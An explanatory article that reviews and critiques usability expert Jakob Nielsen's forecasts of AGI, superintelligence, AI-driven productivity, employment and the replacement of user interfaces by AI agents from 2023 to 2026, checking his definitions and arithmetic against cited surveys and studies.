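# Jakob Nielsen's forecasts of AGI and superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

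## Who Jakob Nielsen is and what he means by AGI and superintelligence

Jakob Nielsen is an expert on usability, the study of how easily people can operate software and websites. Since 2024 he has also published dated forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level ability, and of superintelligence, AI that outdoes people altogether. He grew up in Denmark, did research at Bell Communications Research and became a Distinguished Engineer at Sun Microsystems. In 1998, according to thexmentor's *The future of ux*, he founded the consulting firm Nielsen Norman Group with Donald Norman, who coined the term "user experience". His ten usability heuristics are rules of thumb for judging a design; the first is to keep users informed of what the system is doing. He has since retired from the firm and now writes a Substack newsletter, *Jakob Nielsen on UX*, and publishes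 on his own site, UX Tigers.

Two abbreviations from his profession recur in the forecasts. The user interface (UI) is the screens, buttons and menus that a person uses to operate software. User experience (UX) is a person's whole experience of using a product or service, and also the name of the profession that researches and designs it. A banking app can have a tidy UI and still give its customers a bad UX if a transfer takes three days and nobody answers the phone.

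Nielsen, who is not an AI researcher, extrapolates from other people's measurements of AI, often by multiplying a published figure by a round guess. In September 2023, in *3 Wishes for AI UX*, he cited a figure from the investment firm Sequoia Capital that daily users made up only 14% of generative AI's monthly users, compared with 60 to 65% for good consumer apps. He concluded that better usability would make people use AI about five times as much (the division gives 4.3 to 4.6). He then assumed another factor of five for newcomers, based only on his own judgment, and arrived at 25 times as much use. When he published his forecasts for 2026, he said he expected some of the specific ones to fail but hoped to be "directionally correct".

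### The 2023 posts: a new kind of interface and no date for AGI

His best-known claim about AI, made in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (May 2023), is that it introduces the first new way of operating computers in 60 years. The article divides the history of computing into three paradigms. In batch processing, which began around 1945, people handed a complete set of instructions to a data center, often as a deck of punched cards, and collected a printout the next morning. One small error could make the whole run worthless. Around 1964, time-sharing brought command-based interaction, in which the user gives one command, looks at the result and decides on the next. Nielsen puts both typed command lines and the graphical interfaces of today's phones in this paradigm, since a person who clicks a menu item is still giving the machine one command at a time.

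He calls the third paradigm "intent-based outcome specification". The user states the result and leaves the steps to the machine. Nielsen's example was a cover for a pulp science-fiction magazine: a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet with two red moons. An illustrator using Photoshop in 2021 would have needed hundreds of commands. Bing Image Creator gave him four candidate pictures in a few seconds. (The "60 years" runs from 1964, so it was 59 when he wrote.)

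Nielsen had his own doubts about this. He disliked the space suits, and fixing them would have taken another round with the AI, which the tools of the time supported poorly. He thought half the population of rich countries probably could not write well enough to get good results from a chatbot. He also saw that people who don't know how a result came about will find it harder to correct. So he predicted a hybrid interface that would combine typed requests with buttons and menus. A month later, ArnoldIT's *Are AI UIs Really Better?* (2023) questioned whether such tools amount to a new paradigm.

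That scepticism has some force, because once users look at a picture and ask for a change, they are taking turns with the computer again, as in the second paradigm. In each turn they now describe the result they want instead of specifying an operation, which is a real change but a smaller one than the title suggests. Nielsen repeats the claim in *Intent by Discovery* and adds that people rarely state their intent in full. For example, someone who asks an AI to plan a trip to Chicago has not told it the budget, which meetings cannot move, or whether it may buy the tickets.

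None of this is a forecast of how capable AI will become, or when. A search of Nielsen's 2023 posts found no date for AGI or superintelligence, and the titles and summaries of his posts from September 2023 to early February 2024 mention neither. The closest term is the "super-AI" he wished for in September 2023, by which he meant a single product that handles text, images, video and sound.

He did date other things that year, nearly all of them economic:

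- In July, in *The AI Revolution Won’t Cause Mass Unemployment* (2023), he wrote that he would not be surprised by a doubling of productivity by the end of the decade, which would make half a billion workers superfluous in their current jobs. He expected most companies in rich countries to finish adopting AI within ten years.
- In August, in *Will AI Cause Wage Stagnation or Growth?* (2023), he treated AI as the second half of a hundred-year computer revolution that began in 1970, with many more gains to come over the next 40 years.
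- In late November, in *UX Roundup* (2023), he guessed at the value of AI once it had matured "in one to two decades": $40 trillion for users beyond what they pay, $2 trillion in profit for makers of applications and $200 billion for the companies that supply the underlying models.

Nielsen's 2023 forecasts are about a very useful tool spreading through firms. He gave no sign that year of expecting machines to outdo every living person within seven years, and his prediction of 40 years of productivity gains would be odd if he had. His dated forecasts of AI surpassing people begin in July 2024, when he called it likely in *The Decade of AI Super-Acceleration* (2024) that AI would exceed top human experts by 2027.

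Nielsen's 2023 post *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* bears directly on his later definitions. In it he proposed the Nielsen Test, which an AI passes if it does a specific task better than the average of the people who normally do it. Judges or instruments score both on the same measure. His main illustration was a Swiss Re study of insurance claims, which found 0.08 bodily-injury claims per million miles for Waymo's self-driving cars and 1.09 for human drivers, a reduction of 93%. Nielsen argued that AI should be compared with average drivers because a driver who has never hurt anyone isn't available to drive everybody else. He borrowed the method from his own field, where researchers routinely time and rate people doing tasks with and without a given tool.

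### Two definitions of AGI

Nielsen defined his terms in *18 Predictions for 2026*, published on 13 January 2026. He did not expect AGI that year, but he conceded that it might well arrive under a loose enough definition, so he gave two stricter ones.

Under the first definition, AGI exists when machines, without human help, do every specific task better and more cheaply than average workers. This amounts to passing the Nielsen Test on every task at once, with an added condition about cost. Nielsen called this definition the most widely accepted precise one and credited it to Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom (2014).

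The credit is wrong, or at least incomplete. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a questionnaire that 170 experts answered in 2012 and 2013 (a short version had come out in 2014). They avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because they did not want respondents to associate the survey with one camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. This definition is much less demanding than Nielsen's because it covers most professions rather than every task, requires the machine only to match people rather than outperform them, and sets no condition on cost.

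The wording he quotes nearly matches that of a later survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Nielsen's version differs only in adding "specific" before "task" and "average" before "human workers". The mix-up is understandable because Grace and colleagues built their definition on the earlier one and kept its name. They also warned that their definition was more demanding, and that surveys using the easier one should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates.

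Any date for AGI, including Nielsen's, means very little without its definition, because a change in wording can move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents a second question, about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Logically it is close to the first. The respondents work on the technology, yet as a group they gave even odds of machines beating people at every task within 45 years, and of full automation of occupations only after 122.

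Nielsen prefers the second definition, in which AGI is a system that learns new skills efficiently, from very little experience, and can therefore solve open-ended problems that its training data did not cover. He credits this definition to the AI researcher François Chollet, which is right in substance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". This measure accounts for the range of tasks a system can learn, how different those tasks are from anything it has encountered, how much knowledge its makers built in, and how much practice it needed. If two systems become equally good at the same game, the one that started with less knowledge and practiced less is more intelligent.

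Chollet measures learning because skill by itself can mislead. He argues that with unlimited training data, developers can give a system as much skill at a given task as they like. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program's skill may come entirely from the intelligence of its programmers. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines, and Chollet extends the argument to nearly every other task.

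Chollet's 2019 paper defined a quantity that a system can have more or less of, whereas Nielsen's sentence is about AGI, which is supposed to be a threshold that a system crosses on some date. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a contest built around Chollet's test, also turns the quantity into a threshold, describing the 2019 definition as one of AGI in terms much like Nielsen's. ARC Prize, the contest's organizer, says on its website that AGI must match the learning efficiency of humans. Nielsen doesn't specify how little experience counts as "very little", so two people could look at the same machine in 2035 and disagree about whether his forecast had come true.

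Testing it raises a further difficulty. Chollet's benchmark, ARC, consists of abstract puzzles that people find easy and that a system cannot solve by memorizing answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring only skill at those puzzles. It finds the opposite problem in definitions based on performance, which can be so loose that existing systems already meet them. This second criticism hardly applies to Nielsen's first definition, which requires a system to perform every task, but the first applies to anyone who would use an ARC score to settle his 2035 date.

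### Superintelligence, and how it could come first

Nielsen defines superintelligence by performance alone, as AI that is better than all living humans at all existing tasks, including the cleverest, most experienced people at each one. This is a much higher standard than the one he recommended in 2023, when he called comparing AI with the best human a fallacy. The two positions are consistent because he was then discussing when to put AI to use, and a hospital can gain from a system that beats its average radiologist.

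The definition is also unusual. Müller and Bostrom quote Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nielsen requires AI to beat the best human by any margin, but on every task, so the definition isn't met if one living person is still better at a single task. Taken literally, "all existing tasks" includes surgery and folding laundry. Grace and colleagues' definition was equally broad, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey that kept it, told respondents to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself the advantage, an exception Nielsen doesn't make.

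Suppose a company trains a system on millions of contracts until it drafts them better than any living lawyer, for a few cents a page. At that one task, the system meets Nielsen's first definition of AGI and performs as well as his definition of superintelligence requires. Now suppose someone gives it a board game invented last week. A ten-year-old understands the game after a few rounds, but the system still makes illegal moves after a thousand, and its makers have to retrain it on a million simulated games before it plays well. However well it ends up playing, it does badly by Chollet's standard, which takes into account how much practice it needed. A system trained this way for every existing job would be superintelligent by Nielsen's definition but would not be AGI by Chollet's. Conversely, a system that could learn any game or trade in an afternoon, but then drafted contracts only about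 as well as a first-year law student, would meet Chollet's standard and fail both of Nielsen's.

Under the first definition, superintelligence can hardly come before AGI, because a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats the average worker, and it would fail to qualify as AGI only if it were too expensive. The second definition allows superintelligence to come first, which is how Nielsen came to move his AGI forecast from about 2027 to 2035 in January 2026 while leaving superintelligence at about 2030.

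Whether that order makes sense depends on whether learning something new is itself an "existing task". People learn unfamiliar software and jobs all the time, and employers pay them to do it. If that counts, a superintelligence has to beat every human at it, and the machine in the example does not qualify. Chollet himself allows that skill at one kind of task, acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks, would demonstrate intelligence. Nielsen expects superintelligence to surpass everyone at inventing better AI, among other things, and it is hard to picture a system doing that while remaining poor at learning anything new. His order still makes sense if "better" refers only to the finished result, so that a machine that wins after a million practice games counts as the better player. On that reading, the years between his two dates are the time until AI can learn with as little practice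 as people need.

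## 2024: expert-level AI by 2027 and a tenfold gain in programming

The first date Nielsen gave for AI as good as the best human experts was 2027. He took the argument from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. A month later, in *The Decade of AI Super-Acceleration*, Nielsen called the essay the best explanation he had seen of AI's long-term trends, and added that it broadly agreed with *Compute Creates Usability*, which he had posted on 16 May 2024. In that post he argued that cheap computing power creates opportunities for easier-to-use software, and that AI will continue the trend.

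### The effective-compute argument

Aschenbrenner separates raw compute, the number of calculations the available chips can perform, from effective compute, which also accounts for how well the software uses them. If engineers find a way to train an equally good model on a third of the chips, effective compute triples without any new hardware.

Nielsen's version of the argument has four steps:

1. Raw compute grows slightly more than threefold a year, and better algorithms contribute about another threefold.
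2. Together they raise effective compute about tenfold a year. (Aschenbrenner (2024) puts each factor at about half an order of magnitude, or 3.16, which makes the product ten.)
3. Four years of tenfold growth make a factor of 10,000. According to Nielsen, this is also what happened between 2019, when GPT-2 could barely write a complete sentence, and 2023, when GPT-4 did very well on high-school exams.
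4. Another factor of 10,000 between 2023 and 2027 should therefore bring another jump of the same size, from a good high-school graduate to the top human experts in most intellectual fields.

Nielsen's wording for the 2027 level varies. In the summary of the July post, he predicted that AI would exceed the top experts, but in the body he predicted only that it would reach their level. By December he was writing of "Ph.D.-level AI", meaning a system with the knowledge of all the world's Ph.D.s in every science. He didn't call any of this AGI. In January 2026 he wrote that he "used to think AGI would arrive around 2027", but a search of his earlier posts found none that used the term for a 2027 forecast. Aschenbrenner did use it, calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and Nielsen was probably thinking of that forecast.

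Aschenbrenner also counts "unhobbling", which means removing restrictions that keep a model from using its abilities. One restriction was how much text a model could take in at once, which developers had already loosened by 2024. Another was that a model starts each conversation afresh. If it could remember all its earlier work, it could run a project for months instead of answering one request at a time.

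Nielsen adds usability to these, since people get better results from the same model when they can control it and understand what it produces. He put no number on this in 2024. In *AI Scaling Laws 4 & 5* (2025) he guessed that 5,000 UX people were working on the design of AI, and that by 2050 there would be more than 50 million, each at least ten times as productive. That makes 100,000 times as much UX work, though this measures effort, not how much better the products become.

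### Does equal growth in compute bring an equal jump in ability?

The factor of 10,000 may be too small. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in four years, producing another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If he is right about the size of the jump, Nielsen's figure is ten times too small, and the remaining growth would take until 2028. Raw compute has also grown a little more slowly than Nielsen assumed. In April 2025 he cited an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that the leading training clusters were growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, the two corrections delay the forecast date only slightly, to about the end of 2028.

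The fourth step is the weak one, because it needs a scale on which the two jumps are equal. Nielsen uses human age as that scale. He reckons that in four years AI went from below the level of a 4-year-old to above that of most 18-year-olds, so it "aged" 14 years. Another 14 years would make it 32 in 2027, but most 32-year-olds are not among the best in the world at anything.

His better reason is the scaling laws, the measured relations between the resources put into AI and its performance. Nielsen describes the returns as logarithmic, which means that performance improves by the same amount each time the input is multiplied by a given factor. On UX Tigers he counts each 100-fold increase in compute and training data as one AI generation, so the 10,000-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 makes two. Each generation would then bring an equal gain on whatever scale the researchers measured. This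 doesn't establish whether a given gain takes a system from exam answers to the judgment of a senior surgeon, and Nielsen has left the equivalent question open for his own profession. In *Estimating AI’s Rate of Progress with UX Design and Research Methods* (2025), he called for research into whether any scaling law holds for AI's skill at UX work.

His account of web design shows how such a curve can flatten. In 1999 he charged $10,000 for half a day's work, and the ten fixes he recommended were enough to double a client's internet business. By 2025 a LinkedIn search for "UX" found 537 employees at the retailer Best Buy, and he supposed that they might improve its online sales by 1% a year. The extra effort had taken websites from terrible to mediocre and then to decent. Nielsen thinks AI has far more room to improve than websites did, and he may well be right, but the compute figures alone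 can't establish that.

The forecast still has a year to run. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee. The test measured the ability to do a job, which depends as much on unhobbling as on knowledge, so a model could fail it and still beat specialists at hard problems in their fields.

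### Why the pace could slow down or speed up

Nielsen did not expect tenfold growth to last. He described 2019 to 2029 as an unusual decade because of three changes that can each happen only once. Investors went from spending little on AI to spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies such as Nvidia began to design chips specifically for AI, and the first few generations of a specialized chip bring large savings that later ones can't repeat. Talented engineers who used to avoid the field moved into it.

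The first cause matters most. In Epoch's April 2025 figures, the cost of a leading cluster grew 1.9-fold a year while its compute grew 2.5-fold, so about 70% of the growth in compute, on a logarithmic scale, came from spending more money. Nielsen concluded that the price of a given amount of compute was falling by 36% a year, but these figures imply 24%. He put the ceiling on spending at tens of trillions of dollars, given a world economy of $140 trillion and people who want most of any new wealth for themselves.

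Progress could instead speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research and produces better AI, which then does better research. Following Aschenbrenner, Nielsen imagined AI doing the work of a million top AI researchers after 2027, about a thousand times as many as were working on the leading models when he wrote. This AI would find better algorithms even while growth in hardware slowed.

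However, a thousand times as many researchers would not necessarily make a thousand times as much progress. Two months earlier, Nielsen had estimated that 100 people produce only about five times as much as 10, because they spend so much time coordinating. By that rule, a thousandfold increase in staff would increase output about 125-fold. Copies of one AI might coordinate better than people do, but they would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments.

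Nielsen wrote that after 2037 "maybe we'll get the singularity", the hypothetical point at which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. He added that unforeseen difficulties may instead slow things down. Together these cover nearly every possibility, so they are hard to count as a forecast.

### A doubled world economy and almost free intelligence

Nielsen mentioned his best-known economic figure, a doubling of world GDP, almost in passing while estimating how much money could go into data centers. In July 2024 he called the doubling likely but gave no date. In February 2025 he wrote that AI could double the $115 trillion world economy over 25 years.

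That comes to 2.8% a year. The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year and would double in that time anyway, so the forecast is only remarkable if AI adds to ordinary growth. Nielsen seems to mean this, since in February 2024 he described AI as a technology that can double economic growth. The economy would then be about four times as large after 25 years. Even that is a modest forecast for a world in which machines match the best experts from 2027. Slow adoption could explain why. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) studied more than a century of change in the US labor market and found that steam power and electricity transformed work profoundly, but over decades.

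Nielsen went further in *Service as a Software* (December 2024), predicting that AI would make intelligence almost free within a decade. The title reverses "software as a service", in which customers rent programs over the internet. In the new version, they buy the finished work instead of a tool for doing it. For example, the luggage company Away had an AI service interview 78 customers about hard and soft suitcases, a job it might otherwise have given to a UX consultant. Away used the findings to design web pages that turned 25% more visitors into buyers than its earlier ones.

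Nielsen's evidence is the falling price of a fixed level of ability. AI as good as the original GPT-4 cost $36 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in March 2023 and $0.15 in December 2024, a 240-fold drop in 21 months, or about 23-fold a year. The newest models were more expensive, and OpenAI had just begun to charge $200 a month for one called o1-Pro. He argued that o1-Pro could often replace professional work costing $20,000 a month, and that the price of each new level of AI would probably fall at least 100-fold in less than two years.

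When expertise gets cheaper, people use it on smaller problems. A $1,000 problem doesn't justify a consultant's $100,000 fee, but at a thousandth of the price the same advice costs $100 and is worth buying. Nielsen expected this to add $50 trillion to the world economy in 20 years. That is $50,000 for each of the world's knowledge workers, who number about a billion, so the estimate seems to value the work at roughly what people charge for it today. If the price falls a thousandfold, the companies selling the AI will collect only a small part of the $50 trillion, and most of the benefit will go to their customers.

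### How a fourfold gain becomes tenfold

In *Peak Programmer ≠ Peak UX* (May 2024), Nielsen forecast that by 2034 AI would triple the productivity of knowledge workers in general and increase that of software development tenfold. He started from studies of GPT-4-class tools, which he summarized as showing productivity gains of 40% for business professionals and 120% for programmers. He suggested that programmers gained more because programming puts the heaviest load on memory, because it is a language task of the kind that suits language models, and because programmers cope better than other people with badly designed tools.

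AI directly accounts for only part of the forecast gain. Nielsen expected it to make an individual developer four times as productive and a UX professional twice as productive. The rest comes from shrinking the team. A group of 100 programmers needs about 12 managers, three directors and a vice president, who together add about a third to its cost. Yet the group produces only five times as much as a group of 10, so each member of the small group gets twice as much done. Multiplying by the fourfold gain from AI gives eight. If the small team's single manager adds 10% to its cost instead of a third, the gain per dollar rises to 9.7, which is close to Nielsen's ten. This may count some of the overhead twice, since time lost to management is also one reason large groups produce less per person. UX teams were smaller and have fewer layers to remove, so their twofold gain grows only to threefold.

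He then estimated how a typical project team would change at a company that already takes UX seriously. His ratios give roughly these numbers:

| Role | Staff in 2023 | Staff in 2034 | Productivity gain | Total work compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 88 | 22 | 10x | 2.5x |
| UX designers | 10 | 20 | 3x | 6x |
| User researchers | 2 | 10 | 3x | 15x |
| Whole team | 100 | 52 | | |

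UX staff go from 12% of the team to 58%. Nielsen reasons that once anyone can build features cheaply, companies will compete on choosing the right ones and making them pleasant to use.

These productivity figures fit poorly with the forecast Nielsen published two months later, in July, that a worker in 2027 could, as he put it, carry 200 Ph.D.s in a lunchbox. A fourfold gain for a programmer seven years after that is very little by comparison. Perhaps people remain the bottleneck because they still have to decide what to build and check the results. Nielsen did not reconcile the two forecasts, and in August he repeated the tenfold team figure alongside the 10,000-fold growth in AI.

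### Why he expected no unemployment

Nielsen argues that cheaper products sell in larger numbers. In *AI Optimism* (2024), he rejects the idea that the world needs only a certain amount of work, which he calls the "fixed work fallacy". In his view, if 10 people can build what used to take 100, the other 90 will build nine more products.

For programmers, this depends on how much more software the world buys. Nielsen wrote in May that project budgets would fall by half and that more than twice as many projects would start. That would keep the total number of jobs steady, but not the number of programming jobs. With 22 developers on each project instead of 88, the number of projects has to quadruple to keep programming jobs steady. If it only doubles, half the programmers need other work. Quadrupling would fit his expectation of ten times as much software, since each project would produce 2.5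 times as much. But it would also require ten times as many UX people, and in December he forecast growth only from 3 million to 10 million by 2034. His staffing example might not apply to companies that neglect UX, which may explain some of the difference.

For the economy as a whole, he relied on history, arguing that farming and then industry destroyed most earlier jobs without leaving most people out of work. He also cited figures from the economist Michael R. Strain. Manufacturing fell from 38% to 8% of the US workforce after the Second World War, while unemployment stayed between 4% and 10% apart from a spike during Covid. The number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1990 to 600,000 in 2010, even as the number of cash machines quadrupled, because tellers moved on to more complicated work with customers.

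This is good evidence that economies find new work for people, but it comes partly from a calm period. Deming and colleagues found less disruption in the US labor market from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. Low unemployment also doesn't mean that the displaced workers did well. Knowable Magazine recounts that the weekly wages of British handloom weavers fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 after power looms arrived, and that real pay in the new factories grew little. Nielsen had conceded in 2023 that average wages typically stay flat for the first 50 years after an economic revolution.

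His own forecasts weaken the analogy further. A farmhand who lost his job to a tractor could go to a factory because a tractor couldn't do factory work. AI that matches the top experts in most intellectual fields could also do many of the new jobs, and people would keep those jobs only where they cost less than AI or where customers wanted a person.

Nielsen expected programmers to fare worse than other workers. He thought 2024 was probably the year of "Peak Programmer", at least in rich countries, after which the profession might shrink as older members retired. Beginners seem to have struggled since then. In April 2026 Nielsen reported job losses among junior staff, and in September he reported that technology job postings since January 2025 had listed 25% fewer skills but required 5% more experience. These changes are consistent with a profession that shrinks by hiring fewer newcomers,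 but they are harder to reconcile with his claim that AI helps less experienced workers most, which should have made juniors more attractive to employers. Job postings do not measure how many programmers are employed, so they cannot show whether that number peaked in 2024. Later that September, Nielsen reported that more people had gained jobs because of AI than had lost them.

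## 2025: superintelligence in 2030 and the end of UI design

### Where the 2030 date comes from

Nielsen seems to have first dated superintelligence to 2030 in his newsletter of 2 December 2024, less than five months after he forecast expert-level AI by 2027. He wrote in a parenthesis that "regular superintelligence is expected around 2030", but didn't say who expected it or why. In January 2025 he repeated the date, again without a calculation. In *Situational Awareness*, the essay behind Nielsen's 2027 forecast, Aschenbrenner had also predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade, so Nielsen may have taken the date from there.

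The December newsletter does contain a calculation, but for 2034, when Nielsen hoped for a "super-superintelligent" AI, dramatically smarter than the cleverest person who ever lived:

1. Ten years bring about three generations of AI, at 100 times the effective compute each, so the total is a million times as much.
2. The AI company xAI was then training its next model on 100,000 Nvidia chips. With no better hardware, the 2034 model would need 100 billion.
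3. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had said that the company could double or triple the performance of its systems every year. Doubling alone gives about a thousandfold gain in ten years, which cuts the number to 100 million.
4. Better algorithms could give another factor of 100, which leaves a million chips. Nielsen considered that feasible.

The last factor is a guess, and the answer depends on it so heavily that the calculation is too imprecise to separate 2030 from 2027 or 2040. In July he put algorithmic improvement at threefold a year, or 59,000-fold in a decade. With that figure, the same calculation gives about 1,700 chips, far fewer than xAI already had.

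On 24 November 2025, Nielsen wrote that training the "advanced superintelligence" of 2035 would take 10,000 times as much compute as training took in 2025. This fits the earlier estimate of a thousandfold gain from better chips and a tenfold increase in their number. He also expected people to use AI 1,000 times as much, and multiplied the two figures to get a ten-million-fold rise in demand. The multiplication is only valid if each use of AI takes 10,000 times as much compute as it did in 2025. Microsoft planned to expand its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months, but he estimated that even this would supply at most a million times as much compute by 2035. He therefore expected severe rationing of compute for the next decade, which is hard to reconcile with his design forecast that nearly everyone will have a capable AI agent by about 2030.

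### How agents would replace websites

An agent is an AI system that is given a goal and carries out the steps itself. In *Hello AI Agents*, Nielsen (2025) used the example of OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that could use a web browser. Operator looks at an image of the page, works out what to do next, clicks or types, and repeats the process until it has finished the task. A person using a website does much the same, and Nielsen concluded that once an agent does it, the person has no reason to see the site. An AI research tool had just compiled a table for him from 35 sources in 38 minutes. He clicked on a few of its citations to check them but never saw the other sites.

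Irrational Technology's *The Interface is Not Dying* objects that people have predicted the end of the graphical interface for at least 30 years. Nielsen himself recalled Clippy, Microsoft's failed office assistant of 1997, and said he had owned an Alexa for about a year and used it almost entirely for timers and the weather forecast. In his view, those systems failed because they couldn't understand context.

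His better argument is that the new agents can use websites built for people. Earlier plans for a "semantic web" required companies to publish a second, machine-readable version of their content. Companies wouldn't pay for this without users, and there was too little content to attract any. Agents don't need the second version, which is a good reason to expect them to spread, though it doesn't prove that people will stop visiting websites. In a study of 3,000 sites at the time, AI accounted for 0.2% of the average site's traffic, which Nielsen took to be visits by agents.

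Booking a flight shows what would change. Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* (2026) lists ten steps on an ordinary travel site, ending with a three-page checkout full of offers for rental cars and insurance. The alternative is a single request for a nonstop flight to Chicago next weekend, under $300 and arriving before 5 PM. In *No More User Interface?* (8 May 2025), Nielsen adopted six stages of AI products from the product designer Luke Wroblewski. For a traveler, they would look roughly like this:

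1. AI works unseen inside the travel site, for example by ranking the flights. The traveler still does all the clicking.
2. She asks a chatbot for advice and then books on the site herself.
3. The chatbot looks up current fares and shows where it found them, so that she can check.
4. An agent plans the booking and fills in the airline's forms. She can change the plan along the way and confirms before it pays.
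5. The agent works in the background. If a meeting moves, it rebooks her within a spending limit, and she can see on a dashboard what it has done.
6. Her agent deals directly with agents belonging to the airline and the hotel. Designers have to settle which agent may approve what, and keep a record in case something goes wrong.

Operator had reached an early version of the fourth stage by February 2025. It could plan a trip on a travel site, but it refused financial transactions and left the user to enter passwords. Nielsen expected enthusiasts to hand over some personal chores by 2027, and people to let agents spend money unsupervised around 2030. He thought it might take ten years for agents to routinely file most people's tax returns. He expected AI to surpass every living accountant five years before that, so he must have expected trust to lag well behind ability. He cited studies of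 partly self-driving cars, which found that trust builds slowly and collapses after a mistake.

*Hello AI Agents* is more cautious than its subtitle, "Goodbye UI Design, RIP Accessibility". In *A look at Jakob Nielsen’s Article on AI Agents*, published on LinkedIn, Frederik Vantroys credits Nielsen with recognizing the shift to agents but objects that he oversimplifies the transition, plays down the risks and ignores important nuances of how people interact with computers. Nielsen seems not to have replied, but his article already answers some of these objections. He advised companies to go slowly with agents for important tasks, to let users confirm or undo critical actions, and to keep their websites for at least ten more years for people who still browse.

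The objection about interaction is harder to answer. People often find out what they want by looking. A traveler may not know that she cares about a balcony until she sees a photograph of one, so her agent needs a screen to show her photographs. Nielsen accepts that pictures will still matter. The hotel's own page, with its layout and menus, would disappear, and the agent's maker would decide how she sees the room.

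### Does accessibility disappear too?

Accessibility means building websites that disabled people can use, for example by coding a page so a screen reader can read it aloud. Nielsen considers accessibility a failure because, more than 25 years after the first guidelines, websites are still hard for disabled people to use. In early 2024 he proposed that AI should instead generate a separate interface for each group, such as an audio-only one for blind people. By February 2025 he saw these interfaces as a stopgap until agents improved. An agent can look at a page as its designer intended, press the buttons for someone who can't use a mouse, and explain the content in whatever form suits its user.

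Nielsen expected disabled people to rely mainly on agents from 2027, earlier than everyone else. Existing websites serve them so badly that they would accept an imperfect agent, and its mistakes would do little harm in many of their first uses, such as reading the news.

The best-known criticisms are from a year earlier and address his 2024 proposal. Roselli (2024), in *Jakob Has Jumped the Shark*, includes the complaint that having an AI choose a simpler experience for disabled people would be "an ugly kind of paternalism". Per Axbom noted that Nielsen's charge of failure would apply equally to usability, Nielsen's own field. Hidde, in *Jakob Nielsen's problematic claims about accessibility*, found no evidence that users wanted such interfaces or that AI could make them, but said companies could already test with disabled users and follow the guidelines.

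Agents weaken the first complaint, because everyone would have an agent and could teach it their own preferences. But they don't remove it, since Nielsen imagined agents rewriting text to suit each user's IQ and education, which extends the paternalism to everybody.

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, describes them as clicking, scrolling and typing much as sighted people do. Besides images of the screen, they can use a page's accessibility tree, the structured description that screen readers also rely on, so good accessibility coding can help agents too. When an agent hands control back, as Operator did for passwords, its user has to use the original page. A blind person who can't use an airline's login form still can't log in. Nielsen conceded that early agents would need a lot of hand-holding, but disabled users can't provide that help on a page they can't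 use. Until agents can finish every task alone, websites need accessible pages wherever a person has to step in, and the agent's own interface has to be accessible throughout.

### The "no UI design" quotation

The most quoted version of Nielsen's forecast is that "there will be no UI design" once superintelligence arrives in 2030. Briefly's *The End of the User Interface?* quotes it from a Medium essay, which cites only "a recent post" by Nielsen. Other pages link the line to *No More User Interface?*, but that article doesn't contain the sentence or mention 2030 or superintelligence. Nielsen asked there whether traditional UI design would die along with user interfaces, and answered "Not entirely".

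The closest match to the quotation is in Nielsen's newsletter of 25 August 2025, which introduced a short video called *No More UI*. He wrote that people would probably use personal agents instead of websites and traditional software. From around 2030, few traditional interfaces would be left and nobody would need web designers. The quotation is a fair summary except for the word "no". Nielsen pointed out that agents have interfaces too, so a handful of companies that make them would still employ UI designers.

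His date for the end of web design had also moved. In February he wanted companies to keep websites for human visitors until at least 2035, which would require designers. In August he expected the need for web designers to end about five years sooner, and he didn't explain the change. He praised the three-year limit on the US government's new National Design Studio, partly because the studio would close before its work became obsolete.

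### How many designers would be left?

Nielsen distinguishes the interface from the experience. In May he wrote that designers would stop drawing screens and start writing the rules that agents follow, such as how much an agent may spend, how it shows that it is unsure, and how patient or pushy it should be. He compared this to service design, which covers the work behind a service as well as what the customer sees. For example, a designer at an airline might no longer lay out the booking form but would decide what a passenger's agent can change without asking and what happens when it books the wrong day.

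Nielsen's forecasts depend heavily on this distinction, because in 2024 he expected a typical project to have twice as many designers by 2034, and the whole UX profession to grow from 3 million people to 10 million. In January 2025 he predicted five times as many UX jobs by 2040. AI would do 75% of the work, but a richer world would buy 20 times as much design, so the remaining quarter would be five times today's total. At the time, he expected living standards to rise tenfold in 20 years. A month later he wrote only of the world economy doubling over 25 years, which would pay for far less design.

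The forecasts don't contradict each other, since UI designers could disappear while other UX jobs multiply, but the numbers are hard to reconcile. If ten companies made agents and each employed 5,000 UI designers, they would employ 50,000 people, less than 2% of today's profession. Nearly all of the 10 million would have to work on services, rules and research. Nielsen expected the growth to come from a boom in software, which he suggested in December 2024 would include children's versions of almost any application for adults. If agents operate that software, much of this demand goes away. He never estimated how many people it takes to write rules for agents, and by November 2025 he expected ten employees to accomplish what used to take thousands.

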